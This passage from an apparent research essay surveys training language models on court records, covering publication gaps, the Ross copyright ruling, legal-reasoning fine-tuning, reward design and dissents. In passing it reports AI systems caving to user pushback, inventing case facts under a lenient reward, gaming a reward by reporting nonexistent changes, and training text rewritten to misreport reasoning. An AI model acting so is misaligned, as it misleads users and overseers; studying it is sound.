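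The same habit makes some forecasts look better than they are. Medvedeva and colleagues mention an earlier system that predicted 70% of the Supreme Court's decisions correctly, but always guessing "reverse" would have come close to that in recent decades.

A sensible compromise would be to train a model's reasoning on hard cases and then check its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur) on an ordinary mix that includes easy questions. If the model gave the worker with the unpaid hours a 60% chance, the developer would know that training on hard cases had made its calibration somewhat worse.

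### Missing judgments and missing voices

Courts also choose which of their decisions to publish. US federal appeals courts mark more than four fifths of their opinions as "unpublished", which means those opinions don't bind later courts. Most are still available online, and they tend to be short applications of settled law. A collection without them is missing most of the easy appeals, but a developer can add them.

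China's gaps are harder to fill. The country's highest court opened a national website for judgments in 2013, and its 2016 rules required courts to publish unless an exception applied. The exceptions include divorces, crimes by minors, state secrets and most disputes that end in mediation. After 2020, courts posted far fewer judgments each year. Weighting can't correct for cases that are never published, because a case's weight is one divided by its chance of publication, and their chance is zero. A developer might not notice that these cases are missing, since the site still holds millions of other judgments.

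Other people are missing from the records because the law barred them from testifying. In *People v. Hall* (1854), the California Supreme Court overturned a white man's murder conviction because the witnesses against him were Chinese. A statute barred Black people and "Indians" from testifying for or against white people, and the court decided that it covered the Chinese as well. The judges based this reading on the history of the word "Indian" and the purpose of the statute. Kolt's group would like models to learn these methods of interpretation, which the court used here to exclude witnesses. The decision also kept Chinese witnesses out of later trials, so the records of those trials lack their testimony.

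Deleting discriminatory opinions from a training set wouldn't restore the testimony, and it would remove the context for the later opinions that rejected them. It seems better to keep the discriminatory opinions and attach the later criticism. Services already track such criticism, but the best known, KeyCite and Shepard's, belong to the commercial publishers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis.

### Who may use the text

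In the United States, federal court opinions are not copyrighted, but publishers can own the copyright in what they add to them. The test case is Ross Intelligence, a company that built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from a database of about ten million opinions.

Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos to teach the system which passages answer which questions. Each memo had a question and four to six passages, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its database, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020.

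In 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to the ABA Journal, he compared an opinion to a block of raw marble, which nobody can copyright, and a headnote to a sculpture, which is creative because the sculptor chooses what to cut away.

An appeals court upheld that ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Fair use allows some copying without permission, but it did not cover Ross's use of the headnotes, because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

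Dave Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misunderstood merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, since there are only so many ways to state a rule of law accurately in a sentence. On December 2 the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

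The ruling protects the editors' summaries but leaves the opinions free to use as training data. A developer can also have a model write new summaries from the opinions, as Nvidia did. The court stressed that Ross's system didn't generate text, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the limits of its reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A developer who wants to correct the record with a publisher's notes, such as notes about which precedents later courts have rejected, will probably have to pay for a licence or redo the work.

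Outside the United States, court opinions can come with conditions on their use. In 2022 the UK National Archives, which publishes judgments from England and Wales, introduced a licence that lets anyone republish them but requires a separate application to analyse them computationally in bulk. Developers who use whichever opinions are easiest to get will therefore train mostly on American ones, which skews their data towards American law before they make any other corrections.

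## What training on legal records has improved

The earliest clear gain from legal text came with BERT, a Google model that is tiny by present standards. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) trained one copy of BERT for a million extra steps on Wikipedia and another for the same number on American court decisions, from a collection of about 3.4 million. Because the amount of training was equal, any difference between the two copies came from the text. A third model was trained only on court decisions, with a vocabulary built from legal writing.

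Their main test, CaseHOLD, has about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. American judges often follow a citation with a short note of what the cited case held. Each question removes one such note, and the model must choose it over four similar notes about other cases. Training on the extra court decisions raised the score (Macro-F1, out of 100) from 62.3 to 68.0, and the model with the legal vocabulary reached 69.5. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version.

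The gain depended on how closely the task resembled the training text. On spotting unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, the copy trained further on court decisions scored 75.0, while the copy trained further on Wikipedia scored 77.3. The model with the legal vocabulary did slightly better than both, at 78.7. Millions of court decisions barely helped with terms of service, which are legal documents, so we shouldn't assume they would help a model advise Sartre's student about leaving his mother.

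Henderson and colleagues then expanded the training text from court opinions to their 35 sources, which include contracts, statutes and casebooks. The first model they trained on this 256-gigabyte collection did about as well as smaller models trained on narrower legal text, so the variety brought no obvious advantage. They thought skill in analogy should carry over from one area of law to another, but this remained a hypothesis. Models of this kind pick an answer without writing out any reasoning, so the early experiments measured familiarity with legal language more than judgment.

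### Four projects that taught models to reason about cases

More recent projects train models to write out their reasoning before they decide. *ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) uses judgments from Saudi Arabia's commercial courts. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a family of models for Chinese law, while *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on Chinese criminal cases. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) prepares separate datasets for statute law and case law.

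| Project | Starting model | Legal training data | Who wrote the reasoning | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 12,012 exercises from commercial cases | The court | Fully correct verdicts from the facts alone | 15.8% | 37.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 60 billion tokens of legal text, then exercises | Mostly a stronger model | Chinese bar exam questions | 44.6% | 62.4% |
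| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 249,000 criminal cases | A stronger model that had seen the judgment | Closeness to the court's sentence (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 2.73 million statute-law and 35,965 case-law examples | A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 | Average over tasks from Chinese judgments (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.78 |

These are large gains, but all four projects started from small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Legal training brought them roughly to the level of much larger general models. Gemma's 37.3% is close to GPT-4o's 38.7%, and the 62.4% on bar exam questions is slightly above GPT-5's 59.4%. None of the projects trained an already strong model on legal records, and such a model may have less to gain.

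### When the court wrote the reasons

Abu Shairah's team had a language model split each court's reasoning into short steps, six on average, and remove the parties' names. The team then trained Gemma on three exercises. In the first, it received the facts and the relevant articles of law and had to produce the reasoning and the verdict. In the second, it also received the reasoning and had to produce only the verdict. The third supplied the verdict and asked for the reasoning, which is the skill that sceptics fear a model will pick up from opinions. The same model was trained on all three, so the results don't show whether the third exercise helped or did harm.

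GPT-4o graded the predicted verdicts. Its "partially correct" grade mostly covered small differences in style and expression. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| What Gemma received | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 15.8 → 37.3 | 51.8 → 38.6 | 32.4 → 24.1 |
| Facts and relevant articles | 29.6 → 45.3 | 40.8 → 35.7 | 29.6 → 19.0 |
| Facts and the court's reasoning | 51.0 → 65.9 | 46.2 → 31.0 | 2.8 → 3.1 |

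When the model was given only the facts, training raised correct verdicts by 21.5 points but lowered incorrect ones by only 8.3. More than half of the gain may therefore come from learning how Saudi courts phrase an order. When the court's reasoning was supplied, incorrect verdicts didn't fall. The best evidence of better reasoning is in the middle row, where incorrect verdicts fell by about a third.

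Language may also explain some of the improvement. On a sample of 100 cases, Gemma got 39% correct in the middle setting before legal training when the team told it to reason in English instead of Arabic. The gain from switching to English was well over half as large as the gain from training.

Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the team gave the models the facts, the articles and only the beginning of the court's reasoning. The trained Gemma beat GPT-4o once three or more steps were missing, so it had evidently learned something about how such arguments continue. But the team didn't train a copy on the same cases with only the verdicts, so the result doesn't show that training on the court's reasons caused the gain.

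### When a stronger model wrote the reasons

Many legal datasets contain only the facts and the outcome, so the other projects had a stronger model, called a teacher, write the steps in between. Li and colleagues had full judgments but still preferred a teacher. They describe judgments as after-the-fact summaries for professionals, which often skip steps such as identifying what the parties disagree about. This is a milder criticism than the sceptics' charge that the stated reasons didn't produce the decision.

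The LegalOne teacher followed a procedure that the team designed with experienced lawyers. To predict a judgment, it established the facts, identified the issues, looked up the rules, applied them and drew a conclusion. Because users rarely supply the statutes, a model then rewrote the text to remove phrases such as "according to the reference materials", so that law the teacher had looked up would read as if recalled from memory. The finished text therefore misreports how the teacher reached its answer, which is a milder form of what sceptics accuse judges of doing.

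Li and colleagues also measured each stage of training. On the bar exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning, 56.4% when the team first trained it on a large body of legal text, and 62.4% after reinforcement learning. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 26.3% after fine-tuning alone, below the 28.1% of the ordinary version its makers released. Training it on the legal text first raised its score to 39.8%. Models seem to need some legal knowledge before they can benefit from examples of reasoning.

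Hu's team worked on a different problem, the length of the reasoning. In standard fine-tuning every token counts equally, so if the reasoning takes 900 tokens and the answer 100, the answer gets a tenth of the weight. (In *Ross*, "we reverse" would count for almost nothing beside dozens of pages of argument.) Hu and colleagues average the two parts separately and minimise

λ × (average loss on the reasoning) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on the answer).

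With λ at 0.5, the answer counts for half, however short it is. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on the Chinese judgments from 0.641 to 0.740, and adding this balancing on the same data raised it to 0.767, so the data improved the score more than the balancing did.

Reinforcement learning added about 0.01. Besides rewarding correct answers, the team had six rewards for features of the reasoning, such as citing statutes that exist and reaching a conclusion consistent with them. Using all six at once worked no better than rewarding correct answers alone. The gain came from adding them one at a time and dropping each when it stopped helping.

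On a test about causation in American case law, the model's score rose from 87.3% to 96.4%. But these scores are consistent with a test of only 55 questions, in which case the model answered five more correctly.

### What a reward for legal reasoning can measure

Kang and colleagues tried to reward the reasoning as well as the result. Their model writes four steps for each case, covering the facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence. The reward is

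*R* = 0.75 × legal correctness + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency.

Legal correctness compares the final answer with the court's. It combines scores for following the required format, naming the right articles of law, naming the right charge, and getting close to the right sentence. For articles and charges the score is precision times recall. A model that names two articles when the court applied only one of them gets ½ × 1 = 0.5. For the sentence, the score is

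exp(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual),

so a prediction of 10 months when the court imposed 12 earns exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The structure score depends on whether all four steps are present and increases with their length, up to a limit. It does not measure their content.

Consistency is the average of three estimates. A simple statistical classifier estimates how well the words of the case support the chosen article, a table built from past cases shows whether that article goes with the charge, and a bell curve shows how typical the sentence is for the charge. On the last estimate, a sentence two standard deviations from the average typically scores about 0.14 instead of 1, even if the court imposed exactly that sentence for good reasons. This lowers the total reward by only about 0.05, but it pushes the model towards average sentences in unusual cases, where judgment matters most.

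A sample answer that the team published shows that the reward can miss claims the case facts don't support. In the case, a man pushes his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes and breaks the neighbour's leg. The model names the right article and charge but proposes a sentence of 10 months instead of the court's 12, partly because the man "voluntarily surrendered" and confessed. Neither appears in the printed facts. The answer still gets full marks for the article and the charge, and 0.61 for the sentence.

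Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't capture why particular facts satisfy a statute or why a neighbouring charge doesn't apply. It also can't give proper credit to a good argument for a result the court rejected, such as Judge Deahl's in *Ross*.

Even so, the reward improved the model. In the 3-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning produced a sentencing score of 0.39. Reinforcement learning that scored only the outcome raised it to 0.45, and the full method, which also gives extra weight to important parts of the reasoning, raised it to 0.54. Three legal experts reviewed the 7-billion-parameter version's answers to 800 cases without knowing which model had produced each answer. They found the sentencing step satisfactory 70% of the time after the full method and 47% after fine-tuning alone.

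The teacher had seen each judgment before explaining it, so its explanations could all have been rationalizations. To check, legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. A model that reasons from the facts should then change its answer. The untrained model changed its answer in the expected direction in 43% of cases, the fine-tuned model in 61%, and the final model in 83%. When the team removed the instruction to reason forwards and let the teacher explain backwards from the answer, the final model did so in only 60%.

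That comparison is close to the test sceptics call for, between opinions that state the ruling first and opinions that state it last. The teacher had the outcome in both versions, so the difference came from how it set out the reasons. The result supports the worry about training on opinions that announce the ruling first, as *Ross* does. It also suggests that editors can reduce the damage by reordering opinions so that the reasoning leads up to the ruling, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of case.

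### Tracing an improvement to its cause

A model can score better on real cases because it knows more law, recognises a court's phrasing or reasons better. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) separates these causes by inventing small systems of rules in which a program can compute both the right answer and the reasons for it. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. Deleting the priority leaves the conflict between the rules unresolved, while deleting the emergency instead means she must stay out.

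Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same number of examples but with different targets. The targets included proofs, which list the rules and facts that decide the case, and rejections, which describe what is wrong with a proposed answer or proof.

| What the examples contained | Correct answers | Correct proofs | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Answers and proofs | 99% | 100% | 0% |
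| Answers, proofs and rejections | 98% | 97% | 95% |

The top row is weaker evidence for training on reasons than it looks. The model trained on answers alone could hardly ever explain its decisions, but it decided every case correctly, including those in which Zhang had edited the facts or rules. Outcomes alone were enough to teach it to decide cases in these tidy worlds. The zeros also exaggerate its failure to explain, since a rejection counted only if every part was right, and the model identified the misused rule 56% of the time.

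The middle row matters more for court records, because majority opinions mostly defend the winning answer. Learning to prove the winning answer did not teach the model to refute a losing one, so a model trained on majority opinions may also need to see the losing argument. This is one reason for interest in dissents.

Zhang's reinforcement learning experiments show a risk of scoring only outcomes. The model compared a case with an edited version and had to say what had changed. Rewarding it only for identifying the change in the answer made it better at that task but worse at telling important edits from trivial ones, because it began to report changes where there were none. A richer reward reduced this problem on familiar kinds of rule system. On unfamiliar kinds, a smaller model named the type of edit correctly 25.8% of the time with or without the richer reward, barely better than guessing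 among the four types.

### Does the improvement reach beyond law?

Nobody appears to have trained a model on court records and then tested it on ethical dilemmas outside law, so the evidence on whether such training transfers is indirect, and it is mixed.

Performance drops even when the harder cases come from the same field. Kang's team trained on cases with a single defendant. The final model's sentence score fell from 0.55 to 0.35 on cases with several defendants. It still beat the model that was only fine-tuned, which scored 0.25, so some of the skill carried over.

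Two of the projects tested their models on questions labelled as ethics. Hu's model improved from 59.6% to 68.8% on questions about whether New York's judicial ethics rules allow a judge to do a particular thing. GPT-5.1, with no special training, scored 83.6%. The largest LegalOne model scored 67.8% on the ethics section of LexEval, a test of Chinese legal ability, compared with 57.6% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. These results are encouraging, but judicial ethics is a body of written rules with official interpretations, so a model can improve at it by getting better at law without getting better at dilemmas that no rule covers.

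The gain furthest from law was in mathematics. LegalOne's reinforcement learning used only legal exercises, but it raised the largest model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 65.6% to 73.2%, and on a general Chinese exam from 65.0% to 70.7%. Li and colleagues think that legal exercises strengthened a general capacity for logic. They may be right, but practice at almost any demanding task might teach a model to work more carefully, and the team didn't run the same training on non-legal exercises for comparison. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, so doing better on them is little evidence of better judgment about questions such as whether to care for one's mother or go to war.

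Training on legal text can also make a model worse at other tasks. Adding the large body of legal text before fine-tuning cut the smallest LegalOne model's score on school arithmetic from 62.6% to 49.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to hold both the new knowledge and the old.

The evidence for training on generated material is better than the evidence for legal records. Training on OpenAI's health conversations improved a model on most tests outside health, and training Claude on its advice about users' dilemmas changed its own conduct in emergencies. Both developers aimed directly at good judgment, while most of the legal projects aimed at agreement with a court or an exam's answer key. That could explain the difference in results as easily as any weakness of legal records.

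### An experiment that would settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same disputes in four forms:

1. the facts and the outcome;
2. the facts and the majority opinion;
3. the facts, the majority opinion and the dissent;
4. the facts and a deliberation that a model wrote for training.

The baseline would be an untrained copy. The facts should come from the parties' filings, and the disputes should postdate the model's pretraining, to limit hindsight and recall of memorized results. Each text should end with the ruling, since Kang's results suggest the order matters.

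It is difficult to give each copy an equal amount of training. An outcome takes a few words and an opinion takes thousands, so equal numbers of cases mean very unequal amounts of text. Researchers could run the experiment once with equal numbers of cases and once with equal amounts of text. They could also train another copy on outcomes padded with irrelevant sentences, because even an unrelated sentence strengthened what de la Fuente and Conmy's small model learned.

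The test would use dilemmas from outside law that resemble nothing in the training data. For example, a manager has heard that half her team may lose their jobs, and one of them is about to buy a house. Such a case has no answer key, but researchers can change one fact at a time and see whether the advice changes. A model with good judgment would take account of whether the rumour came from the chief executive or a stranger, but ignore the manager's nationality. People who didn't know which copy had written each answer could rate the explanations separately.

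The three views predict different results. If court reasoning teaches judgment, the copies trained on opinions should respond to the right facts more often than the copy trained on outcomes. If opinions mainly teach justification, those copies should give explanations that raters prefer but make no better decisions. If deliberation works best when somebody writes it for the model, the last copy should beat the others.

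Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, even with five runs of each version, because Kang's team trained their 3-billion-parameter model in 53 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Preparing the dilemmas would take more effort. Researchers would need about 1,500 dilemmas to detect a rise from 60% to 65% with the usual statistical safeguards, or somewhat fewer if every copy answers the same ones. People would also have to agree beforehand on which facts ought to matter in each dilemma.

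## Do dissents teach a model to weigh both sides?

Majority opinions alone show a model only one route from the facts to an answer. A dissenting judge starts from much the same facts, reaches the opposite answer, and has to deal with the majority's best argument. Judges usually exchange drafts before they publish, so the majority can reply too.

A model trained only on Shanker's majority opinion in *Ross* might learn that a missing temperature reading defeats the prosecution. A model that also saw Deahl's dissent could learn that the missing reading is decisive only under a strict view of proof.

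Dissents also contain refutations, and Zhang's small model needed refutations in its training data before it could explain what was wrong with a bad answer. But Zhang used invented rule systems, where a program could check which refutations were sound. In a split decision, each side tries to refute the other, and the only other information in the record is which side had more votes.

### Both opinions are advocacy

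A majority opinion and its dissent resemble the two parties' briefs, and neither is an impartial weighing of the two sides. Both judges have voted by the time they publish, and each wants to show that the other is wrong. They weighed the two sides earlier, in their heads or in private discussions, and nobody published that weighing.

Some judges also write dissents to do more than explain a vote. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to complain about years of unequal pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg urged Congress in her dissent to correct the ruling, and Congress did so in 2009. Other judges dissent to catch the attention of a higher court, or to give lawyers an argument for a later case. Dissenters with these aims have reason to make the majority's rule sound broader and more harmful than it is. A model that learned the law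 from dissenters' descriptions of it would get much of it wrong.

Judges can also have strategic reasons not to dissent. A dissent takes time to write and may irritate colleagues the judge will sit with for years, so a judge with mild doubts may join the majority. Some decisions are therefore unanimous even though the judges did not fully agree.

Party matters as well, at least on the US Supreme Court. In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) compared the justices' votes in 290 cases from 2010 to 2016. Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, both nominated by Democratic presidents, had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 means they always voted alike. Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas, both nominated by Republican presidents, had a correlation of 0.47. For Ginsburg and Thomas it was −0.28. These correlations are only moderate, and Hamilton concludes that justices vote on a mixture of precedent and preference. Justices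 seldom acknowledge the preference in their opinions, whether they are dissenting or writing for the majority.

### How models answer split Supreme Court cases

Before training a model on dissents, it helps to know whether current models can already see a dissenter's side. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, LePhilBench, in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* It uses 489 Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. For 110 of the cases, three annotators with legal training read both opinions and answered 14 questions about each author's outlook, such as whether the author interpreted laws by their text or purpose. Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time.

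In the main experiment, ten recent models predicted how one justice had answered a yes-or-no legal question. Their input included the question and a summary of the facts, but not the justice's name or whether the justice had been in the majority. One of the two versions also included a profile of the justice, a set of 14 numbers that a language model had worked out from the justice's earlier opinions.

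| What the models had | Correct for majority authors | Correct for dissenters | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and question | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Facts, question and profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The 50% in the top row follows from the design. The two authors in a case gave opposite answers and the model saw identical text for both, so any reply matched exactly one of them. The other two figures show that the models nearly always sided with the Court when given no profile.

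The profiles helped. Accuracy for dissenters rose by 31 points, while accuracy for majority authors fell by 8. A profile that merely confused the models would have left the overall score at 50%. The gain also didn't depend on the question closest to party politics, which asked whether the author favoured limited or active government. Without that answer, the profiles still raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 12 for full profiles built in the same way. (The other 13 answers may still reveal a good deal about party.)

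Even so, only two of the ten models were right about dissenters more than half the time, and the better of them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, reached 57%. Claude Opus 5, which gave the Court's answer 97% of the time without a profile, was right about dissenters 49% of the time when given one.

### Why the models side with the Court

The models may just have remembered who won. Supreme Court decisions are widely covered, and the latest case in the test dates from June 2025, well before most of these models came out. Zheng and colleagues describe the models as mostly recalling the Court's judgment, though they concede that memory of particular cases is hard to separate from a general grasp of legal reasoning.

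The summaries may also have favoured the majority. Most of the case material came from Oyez, a website about the Supreme Court, and anyone who wrote or revised a summary after the decision could easily have followed the majority's version of events. This would be the same kind of hindsight leakage that Watson's team found in tribunal cases.

The models may instead have agreed with the majority because it usually had the better legal argument. That would be the most encouraging explanation, but 91% agreement is suspiciously high for cases that divided the country's most senior judges.

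Cases that a model could not have memorized can help us choose between these explanations. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term started. They predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but conventional measures overstated their performance.

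*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) adds evidence from courts that attract less attention. Five of its cases come from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's dataset of 500 legal questions, which was built from split decisions of US appeals courts. Another ten are recent split decisions, five from England and Wales and five from Ireland. A language model summarised each case from all its opinions, including dissents, which should reduce any slant towards the winner. Models acting as judges then decided each case many times, after reading arguments for both sides.

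Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one party in 13 of the 15 cases, and that party had won in 6 of them. GPT-5.1 sided with the winner in 5 of 11 cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 6 of 12. If models agreed with the Supreme Court because they recognise the stronger legal case, they should have favoured the winners here too. Fifteen cases are too few to be sure, and hearing both sides may have made the models less likely to favour the winner. Still, these lower rates suggest that memory or slanted summaries explain the 91% better than legal merit does.

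If a model has already memorized which side won a case, it can treat the dissent as the losing argument from the first line and learn nothing about weighing both sides. Obscure split decisions would therefore make better training exercises than famous ones, because the model is less likely to have memorized their outcomes.

### Whether a model holds steady between two arguments

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their 500 questions to test whether a model gives the same answer twice. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again, even with the settings that make their output least random.

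Newer models also sometimes change their answers. When Suttle and Lillis gave models only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned its usual answer in 95–97% of trials, depending on how much reasoning it could do. GPT-5.1 did so in 89–93% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89–92%. For the least consistent small models, the figure was just over 70%.

The study mainly aimed to measure how far a skilled advocate can sway a model. Four models of different ability wrote short arguments for each side of the 15 cases, and 20 judge set-ups (various models, some at more than one reasoning level) picked the winner. The advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

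Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins over *n* trials. An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives |75 − 25|/200 = 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs of advocates the score varied a lot. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 66% to 79%.

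A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a good judge should respond to a better argument. A low score may only mean that the judge is guessing, since tossing a coin would score zero. The smallest version of GPT-5, with its reasoning turned down, had one of the lowest scores, but it was probably guessing, because swapping the order of the two arguments changed its verdict 58% of the time.

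Swapping the order is a useful check because no law makes the answer depend on which side speaks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of these tests, GPT-5.1 in 14–17%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16–18%. Law reports always print the majority opinion before the dissent. Anyone training a model on pairs of opinions should therefore shuffle the order within each pair, or the model may learn that the first opinion is the winning one.

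Other results suggest that models respond to things besides legal merit. Two law graduates compared the advocates' arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's highest, as the judge models did. The judge models found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

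The clearest sign of deference came when a model was given an argument for only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning level, first decided each case without arguments. When it received the case again from scratch, with an argument for the other party, it changed its answer 11% of the time. When a user made the same kind of argument in reply to its first answer, it changed its answer 55% of the time. The model was evidently deferring to the user more than responding to the argument. Training on dissents could make this worse if each example showed a first answer, then an objection, then a reversal.

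### A divided vote as a training target

The simplest way to use a dissent ignores what it says and keeps only the vote. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to "reverse" in *Ross*. If the label names a single answer, the loss is −ln *p*, the same penalty as in pretraining. If the label is soft and follows the 2–1 vote, the loss is the cross-entropy

−(2/3) ln *p* − (1/3) ln(1 − *p*).

| Probability the model gives to "reverse" | Loss with a single-answer label | Loss with the 2–1 soft label |
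|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

With the single-answer label, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a case that divided the court. With the soft label, an answer of 0.95 has a much higher loss than an answer of two thirds. The slope of the soft loss is −2/(3*p*) + 1/(3(1 − *p*)), which equals zero at *p* = 2/3, where the loss is lowest. The loss there is still 0.64 because the vote was divided.

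When the two opinions are separate training examples, the majority's ends in "reverse" and the dissent's in "affirm", and each appears once, however many judges signed it. If the answer comes straight after the facts, the average loss is lowest at *p* = 1/2. To restore the target of two thirds, the editor would have to count the majority's example twice.

The effect is different again when the reasons come before the answer. A model that has written four pages on the lack of any temperature reading can predict "reverse" with near certainty. Its uncertainty appears earlier, in the first few sentences, where it has to begin one line of argument or the other. The rest of the answer then supports that side. Someone who asked it about *Ross* many times might get Shanker's view in half of the answers and Deahl's in the other half, but never a comparison of the two.

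### What a vote measures

Two thirds is a reasonable but rough estimate of how likely a judge on that court was to vote for reversal, and a poor estimate of how likely reversal was to be correct. To see why the first estimate is rough, suppose that 70% of a large court's judges would reverse in some case, and that the court picks three judges at random, who vote independently.

| Panel's vote | How often it happens | Soft label for "reverse" |
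|---|---|---|
| 3–0 to reverse | 34% | 1 |
| 2–1 to reverse | 44% | 2/3 |
| 2–1 to affirm | 19% | 1/3 |
| 3–0 to affirm | 3% | 0 |

The same dispute could therefore get any of four labels. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with ordinary annotators. Soft labels from three to five people slightly improved a model's match to human opinion, but so few votes may not show what the wider crowd thinks.

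A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but not of appointments. If a justice in a 5–4 majority retires and the successor takes the other view, the label for the same dispute changes from 5/9 to 4/9, even though the facts and the law are the same. Votes contain enough information about the voters that *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) could place 15 justices and 32 language models on a single ideological scale using their answers in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models were closer together on that scale than the justices were, and they generally agreed with each party's appointees about equally often.

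Near-unanimity does not make a decision right either. In *Buck v. Bell*, eight of the nine justices voted to uphold compulsory sterilization. A soft label based on the vote would assign 89% to their answer. The one dissenter, Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion, so the case has no opposing argument for a model to learn from. Later events may show that an agency was right to dissent from an intelligence estimate, but a judge's dissent is usually vindicated only if later judges agree with it.

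### Soft labels in practice

Outside law, soft labels, which record the spread of annotators' answers, have worked well. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports tests on three sets of images and text where annotators disagreed. Models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as models trained on single answers. Their predictions were also closer to the annotators' spread, with a standard measure of the gap falling by 32% on average.

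Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) tested the method on real judges' votes in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*. They collected votes from about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases and fine-tuned LegalBERT, a small legal language model, to predict which of the alleged violations the court had found. The table compares the results for ordinary and soft labels. Accuracy is an average F1 score from 0 to 100, and the gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes.

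| | Ordinary labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, unanimous votes | 69.3 | 67.3 |
| Accuracy score, split votes | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| Gap from the vote, unanimous votes | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| Gap from the vote, split votes | 41.0 | 40.7 |

The soft labels barely brought the model closer to the judges, and its accuracy fell, especially on split votes. The fall is uncertain because the test included only 112 split votes and scores varied by four or five points between training runs. The effect was probably weak in part because the labels hardly changed. Only about 7% of the votes were split, and about 60% of the splits on seven-judge panels had a single dissenter, which lowers the label only from 1 to 6/7, or 0.86.

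The judges also split slightly more often in cases against countries with a high democracy rating. A model would have to learn that pattern to match the votes, although a country's reputation shouldn't affect whether it violated someone's rights.

Disagreement among experts may be more useful as a warning that a case is hard. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether passages from French judgments applied particular articles of the Civil Code without naming them. The first two experts disagreed on a third of the 1,015 passages, and another expert decided those. Of the passages that the best system wrongly flagged as applying an article, two thirds were ones the first two experts had disagreed on.

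A false alarm is possible only where the article didn't apply, and the experts had disputed 56% of those passages, so the two-thirds share is only somewhat higher than chance would produce. But the same pattern appeared in all ten models the team tested. A developer could use dissents to find hard cases for practice, without treating the vote as the right probability.

### Learning from the opposing opinion

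The arguments in a dissent are useful only if the training exercise makes the model read or write them. A split decision can supply at least three kinds of exercise.

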